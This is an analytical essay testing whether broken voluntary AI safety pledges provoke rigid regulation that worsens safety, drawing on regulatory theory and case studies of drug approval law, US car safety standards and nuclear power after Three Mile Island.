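# Do broken voluntary AI safety pledges lead to rigid regulation that makes safety worse?

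## The claim and how to test it

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by companies to follow safety practices that no law requires. The companies that make them build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Several of these companies gave the White House a set of pledges in July 2023. Two months later Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). This was an early safety framework, a document setting out how a company will test its frontier models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. Other developers then published their own. Companies have since failed to keep some of these promises and weakened or withdrawn others.

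One worry about that record concerns politics. If companies break their safety promises, the public will stop trusting them, legislators will respond with rigid law, and the rigid law will leave people less safe than a better one would have. Taken apart, the claim has five steps:

1. Companies break their pledges.
2. The breaches lower trust in the companies.
3. Distrust leads legislators to pass laws.
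4. Those laws are prescriptive, which means that they fix the specific action, design or technology a company must use.
5. Prescriptive law makes safety worse than the realistic alternative would have.

Each step can fail while the others hold. A company can break a pledge without losing public trust if few people outside the industry have heard of the pledge. Trust can also collapse without any law following. *Regulation and Regulatory Processes* (Coglianese and Kagan, 2007), a survey of decades of research on how governments make and enforce rules, reports that oil spills, industrial accidents and financial scandals do not automatically produce new regulation. The costs of a new rule usually fall on a few companies, which can lobby against it, while the benefits are spread over millions of people who find it hard to organise. A law that does pass may not be rigid, since it may only require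 companies to publish documents, and even a very rigid law may save lives.

The last step also has a modest and a strong version. The modest version is that a prescriptive law is less safe than a better-designed one, and the strong version is that it is more dangerous than having no law at all. Evidence for the modest version gives little support to the strong one. For example, a law that prevents half of all accidents is worse than one that would have prevented three quarters, but it is still much better than no law.

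### Kinds of rule

One example is a pledge to protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, from theft. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that a thief could then get around the developer's protections and use the model's abilities for a fraction of what the training cost. Suppose that a company has pledged to protect its weights from well-funded criminals, and that a legislature wants to put the pledge into law. The legislature could do so in several quite different ways, which Carrigan and Harrington compare in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2015), drawing in part on a 2003 article by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer.

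A prescriptive rule might require the company to keep its weights only on machines with no internet connection, and to have two named employees approve every copy. Carrigan and Harrington consider clarity the main benefit, for both the company and the inspector. The drawback is that such a rule can keep security technology from improving, because the company gets no credit for inventing a better way to protect the weights.

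A performance-based rule sets the required result and lets the company choose the method. The legislature might require that a model's weights stay secure through a month of attacks by a hired team of a specified skill level. Companies can then look for the cheapest defence that works, though they have no reason to exceed the standard. The regulator also has to measure the result, which is difficult for theft because an unnoticed theft looks the same as no theft.

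Under a management-based rule, a company must analyse its own risks, write a plan and follow it. For example, it would have to work out how thieves might reach the weights, such as by bribing an engineer or compromising a supplier, and prepare for each route. The plan can fit the company's systems, which the company knows better than any legislator does. But a regulator will struggle to tell a serious plan from one written for show, and Carrigan and Harrington note that some laws of this type don't require the company to carry out its plan.

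A disclosure rule requires a company to publish or report information but does not dictate how the company behaves. The company would have to describe how it guards its model weights and report any theft within, say, three days. It could guard them badly as long as it disclosed this. Disclosure costs companies little, but it works only if customers or the public read the information, understand it and react.

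John Braithwaite's *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) describes another arrangement, which is especially relevant to AI because companies already write their own safety frameworks. The government requires each company to write rules for its own circumstances. An agency approves them or sends them back as too lax, after citizens' groups have had a chance to comment. The company sets up an independent group of internal inspectors, and the government's inspectors mostly check on that group. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the agency or face prosecution. Breaking the approved rules is also punishable by law. In the example, once the agency had approved the company's promise that no employee acting alone can copy the weights, a court could enforce it. A contributor to *Regulatory Theory* says the article set the stage for *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the better-known book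 by Braithwaite and Ian Ayres.

Braithwaite relied on company inspectors because they could inspect more thoroughly than the government did. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug firm, headquarters sent inspectors twice a year, usually three, who arrived unannounced and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew the date. But a company that can find its own violations may not want to fix them. Braithwaite argued that voluntary programmes stop violations that cost the company money, but that companies commonly ignore recommendations that would cost them more than a little, so he wanted the programmes backed by law.

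These categories overlap. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) treats enforced self-regulation as another name for management-based regulation, although Braithwaite's version adds agency approval of the company's own rules and punishment for breaking them. A performance standard for one very specific technology is close to a prescriptive rule. Schuett and colleagues prefer a spectrum from general principles to specific rules, with a separate choice for each requirement. They would keep requirements for testing dangerous abilities fairly general, since developers know best how to elicit those abilities from their own models. They place requirements for protecting model weights nearer the middle. The right controls depend on technical details and the field is young, but national security experts know a good deal about determined thieves and have already helped to write fairly prescriptive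 guidelines. A detailed rule may therefore be a mistake for one AI risk and reasonable for another.

### Which changes count as breaches

Suppose the company promised in January to have its defences against well-funded criminals ready by the end of June. Missing that deadline would be a breach, whatever the excuse.

If the company announces in May that it will now defend only against lone hackers, it has openly weakened the pledge, and whether this is a breach depends on what it originally promised. In *The case for targeted regulation*, an October 2024 post, Anthropic described the RSP as a policy it would keep rethinking as it learned more, so a change to that document does not by itself break a promise. Still, a company that weakens a requirement weeks before it has to meet it invites more suspicion than one that does so years ahead. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pause commitments,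 which were promises to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards were not ready, and whether that was a breach is disputed.

A silent change, which is harder to spot, is any material change that the company's own account of its revision does not identify. A change is material if it alters what a commitment covers, when it applies, whom it binds, how strongly it binds them, what the company discloses or what consequences follow. If the company had deleted "well-funded" from its pledge and listed only minor clarifications, that would be a silent change, even if a careless editor caused it. A silent change is plainly a breach if the company had promised to announce its revisions. Even without such a promise, it defeats much of the point of a public pledge, because people cannot object to a change they have not noticed.

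Some revisions improve a pledge. For example, a company might discover that the attack test it promised misses the most common method of theft, explain this, and substitute a harder test. The change departs from the pledge's wording but leaves nobody less protected, so counting it as a breach would make companies look less reliable than they are.

Anthropic conceded in the same post that neither the public nor lawmakers could verify whether any company was following its framework. The recorded breaches are therefore only those that somebody noticed, and some loss of trust may come from suspicion rather than a known breach.

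### How a strict rule could raise or lower risk

A strict rule can go out of date, leaving companies to obey a security standard that attackers have learned to defeat. It can move engineers from real defences to paperwork. It can make the regulated product so slow or expensive that people turn to a more dangerous substitute, such as a model from a developer beyond the law's reach. And if companies expect punishment for every incident, they have a reason not to report incidents. Braithwaite found a mild form of this in the drug industry, where an American executive told him that staff were instructed to answer only the questions government inspectors asked.

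Braithwaite also reports an argument from Viscusi and Zeckhauser that a stricter standard can make the outcome worse. A company complies when the cost of complying, *c*, is less than the penalty it can expect for a violation, *p* × *F*, where *p* is the chance that the regulator catches the violation and *F* is what the company then loses. A stricter standard raises *c* steeply and leaves *p* × *F* about the same, so the companies that still comply do better, but others stop complying and risk the penalty. In an invented example, ten factories would each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant if there were no limit. Under a limit of 50 tonnes each, all ten comply and the total is 500 tonnes. If the government cuts the limit to 30 and four factories stop complying, the total rises to 580. This result depends on weak enforcement, because the government can keep the four factories complying if it raises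 inspections or fines along with the standard.

On the other side, a strict rule binds the worst companies, which are the least likely to make a voluntary promise or to keep one. It also keeps a company that spends heavily on security from losing ground to a rival that does not. Inspectors can check whether a company has done a specific thing much more easily than whether it has acted responsibly. Coglianese (2024) describes a long-standing assumption among regulators that most businesses will comply as long as the agency punishes the few bad ones, since no business wants to follow rules that others get away with breaking. He argues that better compliance takes more than this. A strict rule protects careful companies from careless rivals only if it is enforced well.

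### Who makes the claim and who rejects it

People usually state only part of the claim. The best-known phrase comes from an October 2024 post in which Anthropic warned that "dragging our feet" could produce "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that holds back progress and fails to prevent harm. Anthropic was warning about delay by governments, though, and did not mention broken pledges. It also asked for a legal duty to publish frameworks like its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), some way to verify what companies said about them, and rules flexible enough to change with the technology.

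Companies have an interest in being lightly regulated, so their warnings about regulation deserve some skepticism. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since moved towards stronger rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he recalls fearing that laws written in 2023 or 2024 would create pointless compliance work and miss the most important risks. Now that the risks are clearer, he wants independent testers to examine powerful models for four specific dangers, the government to have the power to block a release, and companies to meet strong security standards for their weights. These rules may also serve Anthropic's interests, since established firms can benefit from rules that keep newcomers out, a possibility that Carrigan and Harrington discuss. Even so, his support for them fits poorly with the idea that binding law will inevitably be bad.

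*Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* presents major American financial laws as the product of crises, in which legislators act when they know little about what went wrong, adopt ready-made solutions that fit the problem badly, and then find the laws very hard to repeal. But a financial crisis is a much larger event than a missed deadline in a safety framework.

Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan's *Going by the Book* (1982) is the classic study of regulators who apply detailed rules to the letter even where this makes little sense. Coglianese and Kagan, who draw on it, link the American taste for such rules to distrust. Left and right each fear that the other side will capture the agencies, so both constrain officials with detailed rules and procedures, and officials protect themselves by following them strictly. This is the closest scholarly support for the claim that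 distrust leads to prescriptive law. But this distrust is an old feature of American politics and is directed at government as well as business, so a broken pledge could only add to what already exists.

Many advocates draw the opposite lesson from broken trust. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and nineteen other organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate that AI companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust and should not set their own safety rules. They asked for, as a minimum, binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for the states to regulate further. They see such law as overdue and waiting for more promises as the danger.

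The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because a law can be binding without being prescriptive, meaning that companies must obey it but it doesn't fix the details of how. Congress could require every developer to meet a demanding performance standard and leave the method open. That would meet the letter's demand for binding standards, though not its other demands, and would avoid the kind of law that the claim warns about. Schuett and colleagues propose something similar for the early years, with general principles in law, close oversight of how companies apply them, and more specific rules as knowledge grows. Their proposal assumes, among other things, that regulators still lack expertise and that developers are best placed to invent safety practices. They accept that more detailed rules might be better from the start where those assumptions fail.

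### What counts as evidence

Testing the last step means comparing measured harm (deaths, injuries, accidents, thefts) with what would otherwise have happened. Pages filed and fines paid show that companies are busy with a law, but they are poor evidence of whether anyone is safer. A fall in harm doesn't prove that regulation worked either, because other causes may explain it. Coglianese and Kagan cite Michael Greenstone's study of the US Clean Air Act of 1970. Sulphur dioxide pollution fell by nearly 80 per cent, but regulation played at most a minor part. They also list cases in which they judge that rules did work, including coal mining, where death rates fell sharply. Comparisons between countries can help, but they need care. American coal miners in Braithwaite's day were three times as likely as British ones to be killed at work, but the two countries' mines may have differed in more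 than their rules.

The earlier steps need other kinds of evidence. Surveys from before and after a breach can show whether trust changed. The text of a law shows how prescriptive it is, and drafts that predate the breach count against the breach as the cause of the law. Researchers also need to look for broken promises that led to no law, because if they start from famous statutes, they will find a scandal behind many of them but miss the scandals after which legislators did nothing.

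The catastrophes that frontier AI safety frameworks aim to prevent have not happened, so nobody can yet count how many a given rule prevented. Older industries have decades of casualty figures, and some went through a similar sequence of promises, scandals and laws.

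## Medicines and cars: safety laws after public scandals, from 1962

The United States tightened its control of medicines in 1962, after a sedative had deformed thousands of children. It began to set federal safety standards for cars under a 1966 law, passed after a book had accused carmakers of neglecting safety. Public anger preceded both laws, but neither scandal involved a broken voluntary pledge, so these cases can't show whether broken promises produce laws. They can help test the last step of the claim, that strict law leaves people less safe than the realistic alternative, because economists and government statisticians have spent decades trying to measure the effects of both laws.

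### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

From 1938, American companies had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. They could start selling if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, and they did not have to show that the drug worked. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry, at first mostly about high prices and extravagant advertising. According to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, the bill Kefauver then introduced lacked the support to pass.

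The thalidomide disaster rescued it. A German company had launched the drug as a sedative in 1956, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. By late 1961, health officials abroad had linked the drug to clusters of babies whose hands grew directly from their shoulders. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* gives a worldwide total of more than 10,000 birth defects.

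Thalidomide never went on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, thought the safety data were insufficient and refused to approve it despite heavy pressure from the American licensee, Merrell. But companies could give unapproved drugs to doctors for "investigation" with almost no supervision. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), reports that Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 doctors this way. About 20,000 patients took them, and the doctors had no legal duty to tell anyone the drug was experimental. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* counts 17 American cases of thalidomide birth defects.

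Kefauver brought the bill back without most of its measures on prices and with new provisions that the FDA had drafted to prevent another thalidomide disaster. Both houses passed it unanimously on 2 October 1962, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012). Companies now had to prove through well-controlled clinical studies that a drug was effective as well as safe. No drug could go on sale until the FDA had approved it, whereas previously the agency's silence had counted as consent. Companies needed a testing plan before they gave a drug to people, most trial subjects had to give informed consent, and manufacturers had to report serious side effects.

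The law's controls on trials responded directly to the scandal by closing the route through which thalidomide had reached American patients. But the requirement to prove effectiveness, which became the most disputed part of the law, would not have stopped thalidomide, because it was an effective sedative. Kefauver had already been campaigning for three years, so although the scandal got the law passed, it shaped only part of the text.

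The new standard of proof took a lot of work to meet. According to Seidman, the drug company Parke-Davis sent the FDA a 27-page application for a drug in 1938, 430 pages for one in 1958, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962, and about 72,000 for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968.

### Did the law cost patients more than it saved?

New drugs became much scarcer. American and foreign companies introduced 233 new chemical entities (compounds never sold before) in the United States from 1957 to 1961, 93 in the next five years, and 76 in the five after that.

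In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of how much of this fall the law caused. His model predicted the number of new drugs from measures of demand for medicine, such as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. He fitted the model to data from 1948 to 1962, used it to forecast how many drugs would have appeared afterwards without the new law, and attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

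Peltzman then estimated how much patients had gained and lost. If companies had been fooling doctors into prescribing useless drugs before 1962, sales of a new drug should have dropped as doctors found out. He compared demand soon after launch with demand four years later and found little difference, so he concluded that waste had been small. In Seidman's summary of the results, patients saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs. They lost $300 million to $400 million from having fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million because weaker competition kept prices up. That is a net loss of $250 million to $350 million a year. An earlier version of the estimate, which Reason's *Drug Regulations* summarised in 1973, gave a range of $250 million to $500 million, or 5 to 10 per cent of what Americans spent on drugs.

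These sums leave out the deaths and injuries that the law was meant to prevent. Peltzman thought it safest to conclude that the law had so far neither added much safety nor blocked any extraordinary advance. But he also compared two hypothetical results of two more years of testing. The testing might avert a disaster like thalidomide, a benefit he valued at $100 million, or delay a breakthrough like the first effective drug for tuberculosis, at a cost of about $1 billion. He judged the second at least as likely as the first, and concluded that Americans would be better off accepting a higher risk of disaster in return for faster progress.

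The FDA replied that the decline had begun before 1962. Peltzman knew this and had designed his model to allow for it. The agency also said that the number of important new drugs had held steady for 22 years. Peltzman answered that such lists were subjective and that an unpublished version of the FDA's list showed a significant fall.

The decline in new drugs after the 1962 law was too large to be explained by the loss of ineffective ones. The law ordered a review of the drugs that the FDA had cleared on safety alone since 1938, and the agency eventually judged about a third of them ineffective. Peltzman's expert sources put the share below a tenth, though he was counting new compounds, while the FDA's review covered thousands of formulations. Even if a third of the 233 new compounds from 1957 to 1961 were ineffective, that leaves about 155 effective ones, compared with 93 of any quality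 in the following five years.

A more basic disagreement was over whether sales show a drug's value. At Senate hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson objected that doctors constantly prescribed some drugs that experts thought they should hardly use at all. If doctors judge medicines poorly, a method that values drugs by what doctors prescribe will overrate the ones the law kept out. Peltzman's dollar figures depend heavily on the assumption that doctors judge medicines well, so they are weaker evidence than the fall in the number of drugs.

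### The comparison with Britain

Peltzman's model also left out other changes around 1962. Companies may have used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s. Thalidomide probably made doctors and companies more cautious whatever the law required, and advances in toxicology made thorough testing more expensive. The economist Stanley Lebergott told the Senate that the number of adventurous drugs would have fallen even if the entire FDA staff "had gone fishing".

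Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), used Britain to separate these causes. British companies faced the same scientific difficulties, and thalidomide had harmed British children. In 1963 Britain began to review the safety of drugs before sale, but it did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. The economists counted the new compounds that each country's industry discovered and introduced per dollar of research. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70 this measure fell by a factor of 5.9 in the United States and 2.8 in Britain. If everything except the 1962 law affected both countries equally, the law roughly doubled the cost of discovering a drug, since 5.9 divided by 2.8 is 2.1.

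Their fuller analysis used an equation of this form:

log(*N*/*E*) = *a* + *b* × *D* + time trends

Here *N* is the number of new American compounds in a year, *E* is research spending about five years earlier, and *D* is 0 before 1962 and 1 from then on. The study set the American trend after 1960 equal to the British decline of 15 per cent a year, so that *b* would measure only the additional American drop. It estimated *b* at −0.85, so the law multiplied the cost of each new drug by *e* to the power 0.85, or about 2.3. Other versions of the equation put this figure as low as 1.8. Even on these estimates, other causes explain more than half of the total rise in costs, so Peltzman was wrong to blame the law for all of it.

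The exact figures are uncertain because the British baseline covers only two years. The comparison may also understate the effect, because British companies that sold to Americans had to meet the FDA's standards too. *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977), an earlier paper by two of the same economists, Grabowski and Vernon, found that drug innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies. None of these findings measure patients' health, and a doubling of research costs harms patients only if it prevents the development of drugs that would have helped them.

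William Wardell, a pharmacologist, studied that question drug by drug, comparing the medicines available in the two countries between 1962 and 1971. He found that the United States lagged well behind. British doctors considered many of the missing drugs important, and introducing drugs faster had caused few additional side effects in Britain. Wardell concluded that Americans had lost more than they gained. One of his examples was a pair of heart drugs that some patients with asthma could take when they couldn't tolerate the American alternative. Seidman notes, however, that further side effects of these drugs emerged after Britain introduced them.

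In 1973 the FDA told the Senate that Americans were not missing any significant drug of proven safety and effectiveness. A year later the head of its drugs bureau withdrew that statement and called any lag in important drugs "an inevitable result of the standards set by our laws". But the wording of the law was only partly responsible. The FDA approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, and staff told Seidman that this was largely because of one official who distrusted drug companies and thought there were enough drugs already. Congress encouraged such caution. The FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise approvals and none about a failure to approve a drug. Such failures produce fewer witnesses than injuries from bad drugs do, because patients who die for lack of a good drug rarely know it.

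There is decent evidence that the law made drugs scarcer and more expensive to develop, but much weaker evidence that it caused more deaths than it prevented. Peltzman came closest to the strong version of the claim, but he compared the law with the 1938 law, which already required evidence of safety, so his work gives no reason to think that patients would be safer with no drug law. Wardell's view fits the modest version of the claim, because he wanted to keep regulation and change its design, for example by releasing promising drugs early to hospitals that could monitor patients closely.

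### Faster approval after 1992

Congress made limited changes to the drug review system thirty years after Kefauver's law. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay the FDA to review their applications, and the agency commits to deadlines in return. The first fee for a full application was $100,000 (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*). For drugs that meet an urgent need, the FDA must finish 90 per cent of reviews within six months. The agency can still reject a drug, and companies must still prove that their drugs work.

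*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008), the final version of that research, estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. It also estimated that at most 56,000 years were lost to drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew as unsafe. The researchers called this figure an extreme upper bound, because it assumes that the reform caused every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

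The economists used very different evidence for the gains and the losses. They estimated the gains by working out the value of earlier access from drug sales and dividing it by the value of a year of life, so they did not observe whether anyone lived longer. They estimated the losses from side effects that doctors, patients and companies chose to report to the FDA, and such reports miss most cases.

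The reports attributed 1,349 deaths to Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 until 2004. But David Graham and colleagues, who studied the records of Californian patients, estimated in 2005 that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 serious heart attacks nationwide, of which 44 per cent were fatal. That would be at least 38,000 deaths. If each death took 16 years of life, as Philipson and colleagues assumed, Vioxx alone took more than 600,000 years, about twice their highest estimate of the reform's benefits. An FDA official dismissed the Vioxx deaths as the output of a mathematical model, and the agency might well have approved the drug under the old deadlines too. One mistaken approval can outweigh years of faster access, and the record of the 1992 reform is therefore much less clear than the 2008 figures suggest.

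Later evidence for faster approval comes from *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021), which found that accelerating the approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had enormous net benefits. Mulligan adds that patients waiting for the FDA to approve a treatment often turn to unproven ones outside its control, so in these cases a strict rule pushes people towards a more dangerous substitute.

### What federal standards did for cars

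In 1965 Ralph Nader, a lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which argued that carmakers knew how to build safer cars and chose not to. General Motors hired private detectives to look into his life, and in March 1966 the company's president apologised for this at a Senate hearing. The affair made Nader famous and damaged the industry's reputation. That September Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which gave the federal government the power to set safety standards for new cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now writes those standards.

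The casualty figures for cars look far better for regulation than those for medicines. Kahane (2015) estimated in *Lives saved by vehicle safety technologies*, a study for NHTSA, that the main safety devices saved over 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts account for 329,715 of these lives and energy-absorbing steering assemblies for 79,989, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*.

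The mandates account for only part of the lives saved. Kahane's count starts six years before the law, and carmakers had begun to fit some of these devices before any federal rule required them. Seat belts also work only when people wear them, and later state laws and public campaigns did much to increase their use. Global NCAP, which promotes crash testing around the world, credits consumer information alongside regulation. Nobody knows how quickly carmakers would have put the same equipment in every car, including the cheapest, under pressure from buyers alone. But if the mandates account for even a tenth of the total, they saved about 60,000 people.

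Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers who feel better protected take more risks, and that this had cancelled out the benefit of the car standards. Some drivers probably do behave this way. But the standards would have made Americans less safe overall only if the extra risk-taking killed more people than the mandated equipment saved.

### The seat-belt interlock

One of the standards was a famous failure. By the early 1970s, cars had seat belts, but most people didn't use them. NHTSA decided to require airbags or automatic belts, which fasten themselves, and meanwhile let carmakers choose between automatic belts and an ignition interlock. The industry chose the interlock, according to The Center for Public Health Law's *The Seat-Belt Story* (2001).

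The National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004) describes the interlock, which the rule specified in great detail. From 15 August 1973, a new car would start only if the driver was seated and had either latched the belt or pulled it out more than four inches. Drivers had silenced earlier warning systems by tying a knot in the belt or by fastening it and tucking it behind the seat, and the interlock was designed to defeat both tricks. A buzzer sounded if anyone unfastened a belt during the trip.

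Drivers hated the interlock. According to the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, Congress received more letters about it than about President Nixon's firing of the Watergate prosecutor. In October 1974, fourteen months after the rule took effect, Congress banned the interlock requirement. The ban, as it stood in the U.S. Code (2009), went well beyond the original complaint. It stopped NHTSA from requiring an interlock, from accepting one as a way of meeting a standard, and from requiring a seat-belt buzzer that lasted longer than eight seconds.

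The interlock failed because drivers would not tolerate it, and no one had to show that it was dangerous. But the backlash may have led to deaths, because it also brought a limit on warning buzzers, a milder measure. Congress did not remove that limit until 2012, and the current section of the U.S. Code, *Nonuse of safety belts*, still bars the agency from requiring an interlock. NHTSA did not finalise a rule requiring belt warnings for rear seats and stronger ones for the front until early 2025. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that the agency has since eased that rule at the industry's request.

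In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Mashaw and David Harfst describe how NHTSA also became reluctant to write new standards in the 1970s and concentrated on recalls of defective cars. They blame the courts more than Congress. Judges demanded elaborate evidence for any standard that would force carmakers to develop new technology, but they readily upheld recalls, which resemble ordinary legal cases about faulty products. They thought the shift was bad for safety because a recall fixes a defect in one model, while a standard can improve every new car. On their account, the lasting damage came from too few rules, which is the opposite of what the claim about rigid law predicts.

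### A pledge that carmakers kept

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a car is about to hit something and the driver has not reacted. In March 2016, twenty carmakers that together sold nearly all the cars in the American market promised NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that they would make it standard on virtually all their light vehicles by September 2022. At the end of 2023, the Institute reported that all twenty had kept the promise, with the system on at least 95 per cent of the cars they built for that market.

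A stricter law came anyway. In November 2021, ten months before the pledge fell due, Congress ordered NHTSA to set a minimum standard for automatic emergency braking, so it was not reacting to a breach. The pledge had also required much less than the technology could do. Its tests used speeds of 12 or 25 miles per hour, and it did not cover pedestrians. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes NHTSA's rule of May 2024, which requires cars to be able to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour without the driver's help, and to detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

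The rule is performance-based, but carmakers still consider it too demanding. Their trade association asked NHTSA to reconsider, but the agency made only small changes in November 2024. The association's president called the decision "disastrous" and said it would frustrate drivers, raise prices and do little for safety. The association went to court on 17 January 2025. Three days later the new Trump administration froze recent regulations for review, and the court put the case on hold.

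In March 2026 the Department of Transportation told the court that it was preparing to amend parts of the rule and give carmakers two more years to comply. As of late April 2026 it had not done so, and the original deadline of September 2029 still applied. Under the voluntary pledge, carmakers put a basic version of the technology into nearly every new car at least six years before the law will require a better one.

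## Nuclear power: what tighter rules after Three Mile Island cost and prevented

People who think strict safety rules can cause deaths often cite nuclear power. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted. They argue that the federal government responded with so many new requirements that reactors became too expensive to build, so power companies burned coal instead, which kills far more people. If they are right on every point, the new rules made Americans less safe.

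As with medicines and cars, no broken voluntary pledge led to the new rules. They followed an accident in an industry that the government already regulated closely, so the case mainly helps test whether rigid regulation makes safety worse.

### The accident and the rules before it

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress then moved regulation to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). To get a permit to build a reactor, and later a licence to run it, a power company had to show that the plant's equipment could withstand a set of hypothetical accidents, above all the sudden rupture of a large cooling pipe. Regulators assumed that a plant that could cope with a large break could also cope with a small one, and they paid much less attention to control room operators than to equipment.

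On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but its fuel kept giving off heat. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape for more than two hours. The control-room indicator showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. Another gauge suggested that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling that would have saved the core. About half of the fuel melted, though very little radiation escaped from the building.

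Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the cooling. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the firm that designed both reactors warned colleagues that this could happen again, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. It found that regulators and operators had come to equate compliance with safety. For example, the company's operator training programme met the NRC's standards, but the commission considered those standards "shallow", according to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety* (1979).

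The Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* recommended strict federal standards. Because meeting such standards "does not guarantee safety", it also called on the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Regulators then tightened the federal rules, and the industry began setting and policing its own standards.

### New federal requirements

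Much of the NRC's response was prescriptive. The agency told plants to install instruments that showed whether the relief valve was really open, put a technical adviser on every shift, review the layout of their control rooms, and help prepare emergency plans for everyone within about ten miles. It also expanded a recent programme that stationed its inspectors permanently at the plants. Congress raised the cap on fines, which had limited the NRC's proposed penalty for Three Mile Island to $155,000.

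Many of these rules corrected a specific fault that the accident had exposed. For example, an instrument that shows the true position of a valve is useful even if the regulator demands it hastily. The rules were also detailed and came soon after a frightening accident, which are the conditions in which we would expect bad law if the claim is right.

### How the industry policed itself

In December 1979 the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a nuclear plant joined. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), presents the changes that followed as a surprising success for self-regulation. The companies were hostages of each other because a second meltdown anywhere might have turned the public against every reactor in the country, so each company had a stake in how the worst of the others ran its plant.

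INPO wrote standards for running a plant well, which went beyond the NRC's requirements and covered management as well as equipment. Every year or two it sent a team to each plant for about two weeks. Some of the inspectors were on loan from other power companies, so they knew where to look for problems, and they took good ideas back to their own companies. The team watched people at work and reported to the company's chief executive. INPO later began grading each plant from 1 (best) to 5.

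The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations kept plants' grades from the public but revealed them at a private annual meeting of the industry's chief executives. An executive with a bad grade had to face peers whose businesses depended on his plant avoiding a meltdown. They ran reactors too, so they could judge his excuses.

The grades also affected insurance. The companies' own mutual insurer, which covers damage to plants, required INPO membership and charged less for plants with good grades. The sums were modest. A separate pool of insurers, which covered harm to the public, charged an average of about $800,000 a year per operating reactor in the 1980s. It could cut this by up to 20 per cent or raise it by up to 30 per cent, depending partly on the plant's record with the NRC. Premiums for the best and worst plants would have differed by about $400,000 a year, which a large reactor could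 lose in a day or so of unplanned shutdown. Losing insurance altogether was a more serious threat, because the NRC required owners to have it.

Peer pressure had limits. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC, whose permission the company needed to run its reactors, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed its case against the leadership with much more success, and the company's top executives left the following year.

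The arrangement resembled Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, with expert industry inspectors backed by a government agency. But the NRC did not have to approve INPO's standards, and the public could not see each plant's scores. The chemical industry's programme in the same decade was not backed by a regulator of comparable power.

### How much of the cost came from safety rules

American reactors became more expensive as companies built more of them. A technology's learning rate is the percentage by which its cost falls each time the total capacity built doubles. Forecasts for nuclear power usually assume a rate between 1 and 10 per cent. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found a rate of −115 per cent across 107 American plants, meaning that each doubling multiplied the cost by 2.15. Costs rose even when companies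 reused a reactor design, and for three of the four standard designs in the study, the first plant was the cheapest.

The study also found that, for one common design, indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72 per cent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. A government cost database of the time listed several causes: safety rules multiplied, designers kept changing their plans in response, crews had to redo finished work, and morale fell. The list does not separate the effects of regulation from those of poor management, since a well-run project might have met the same rules at a lower cost.

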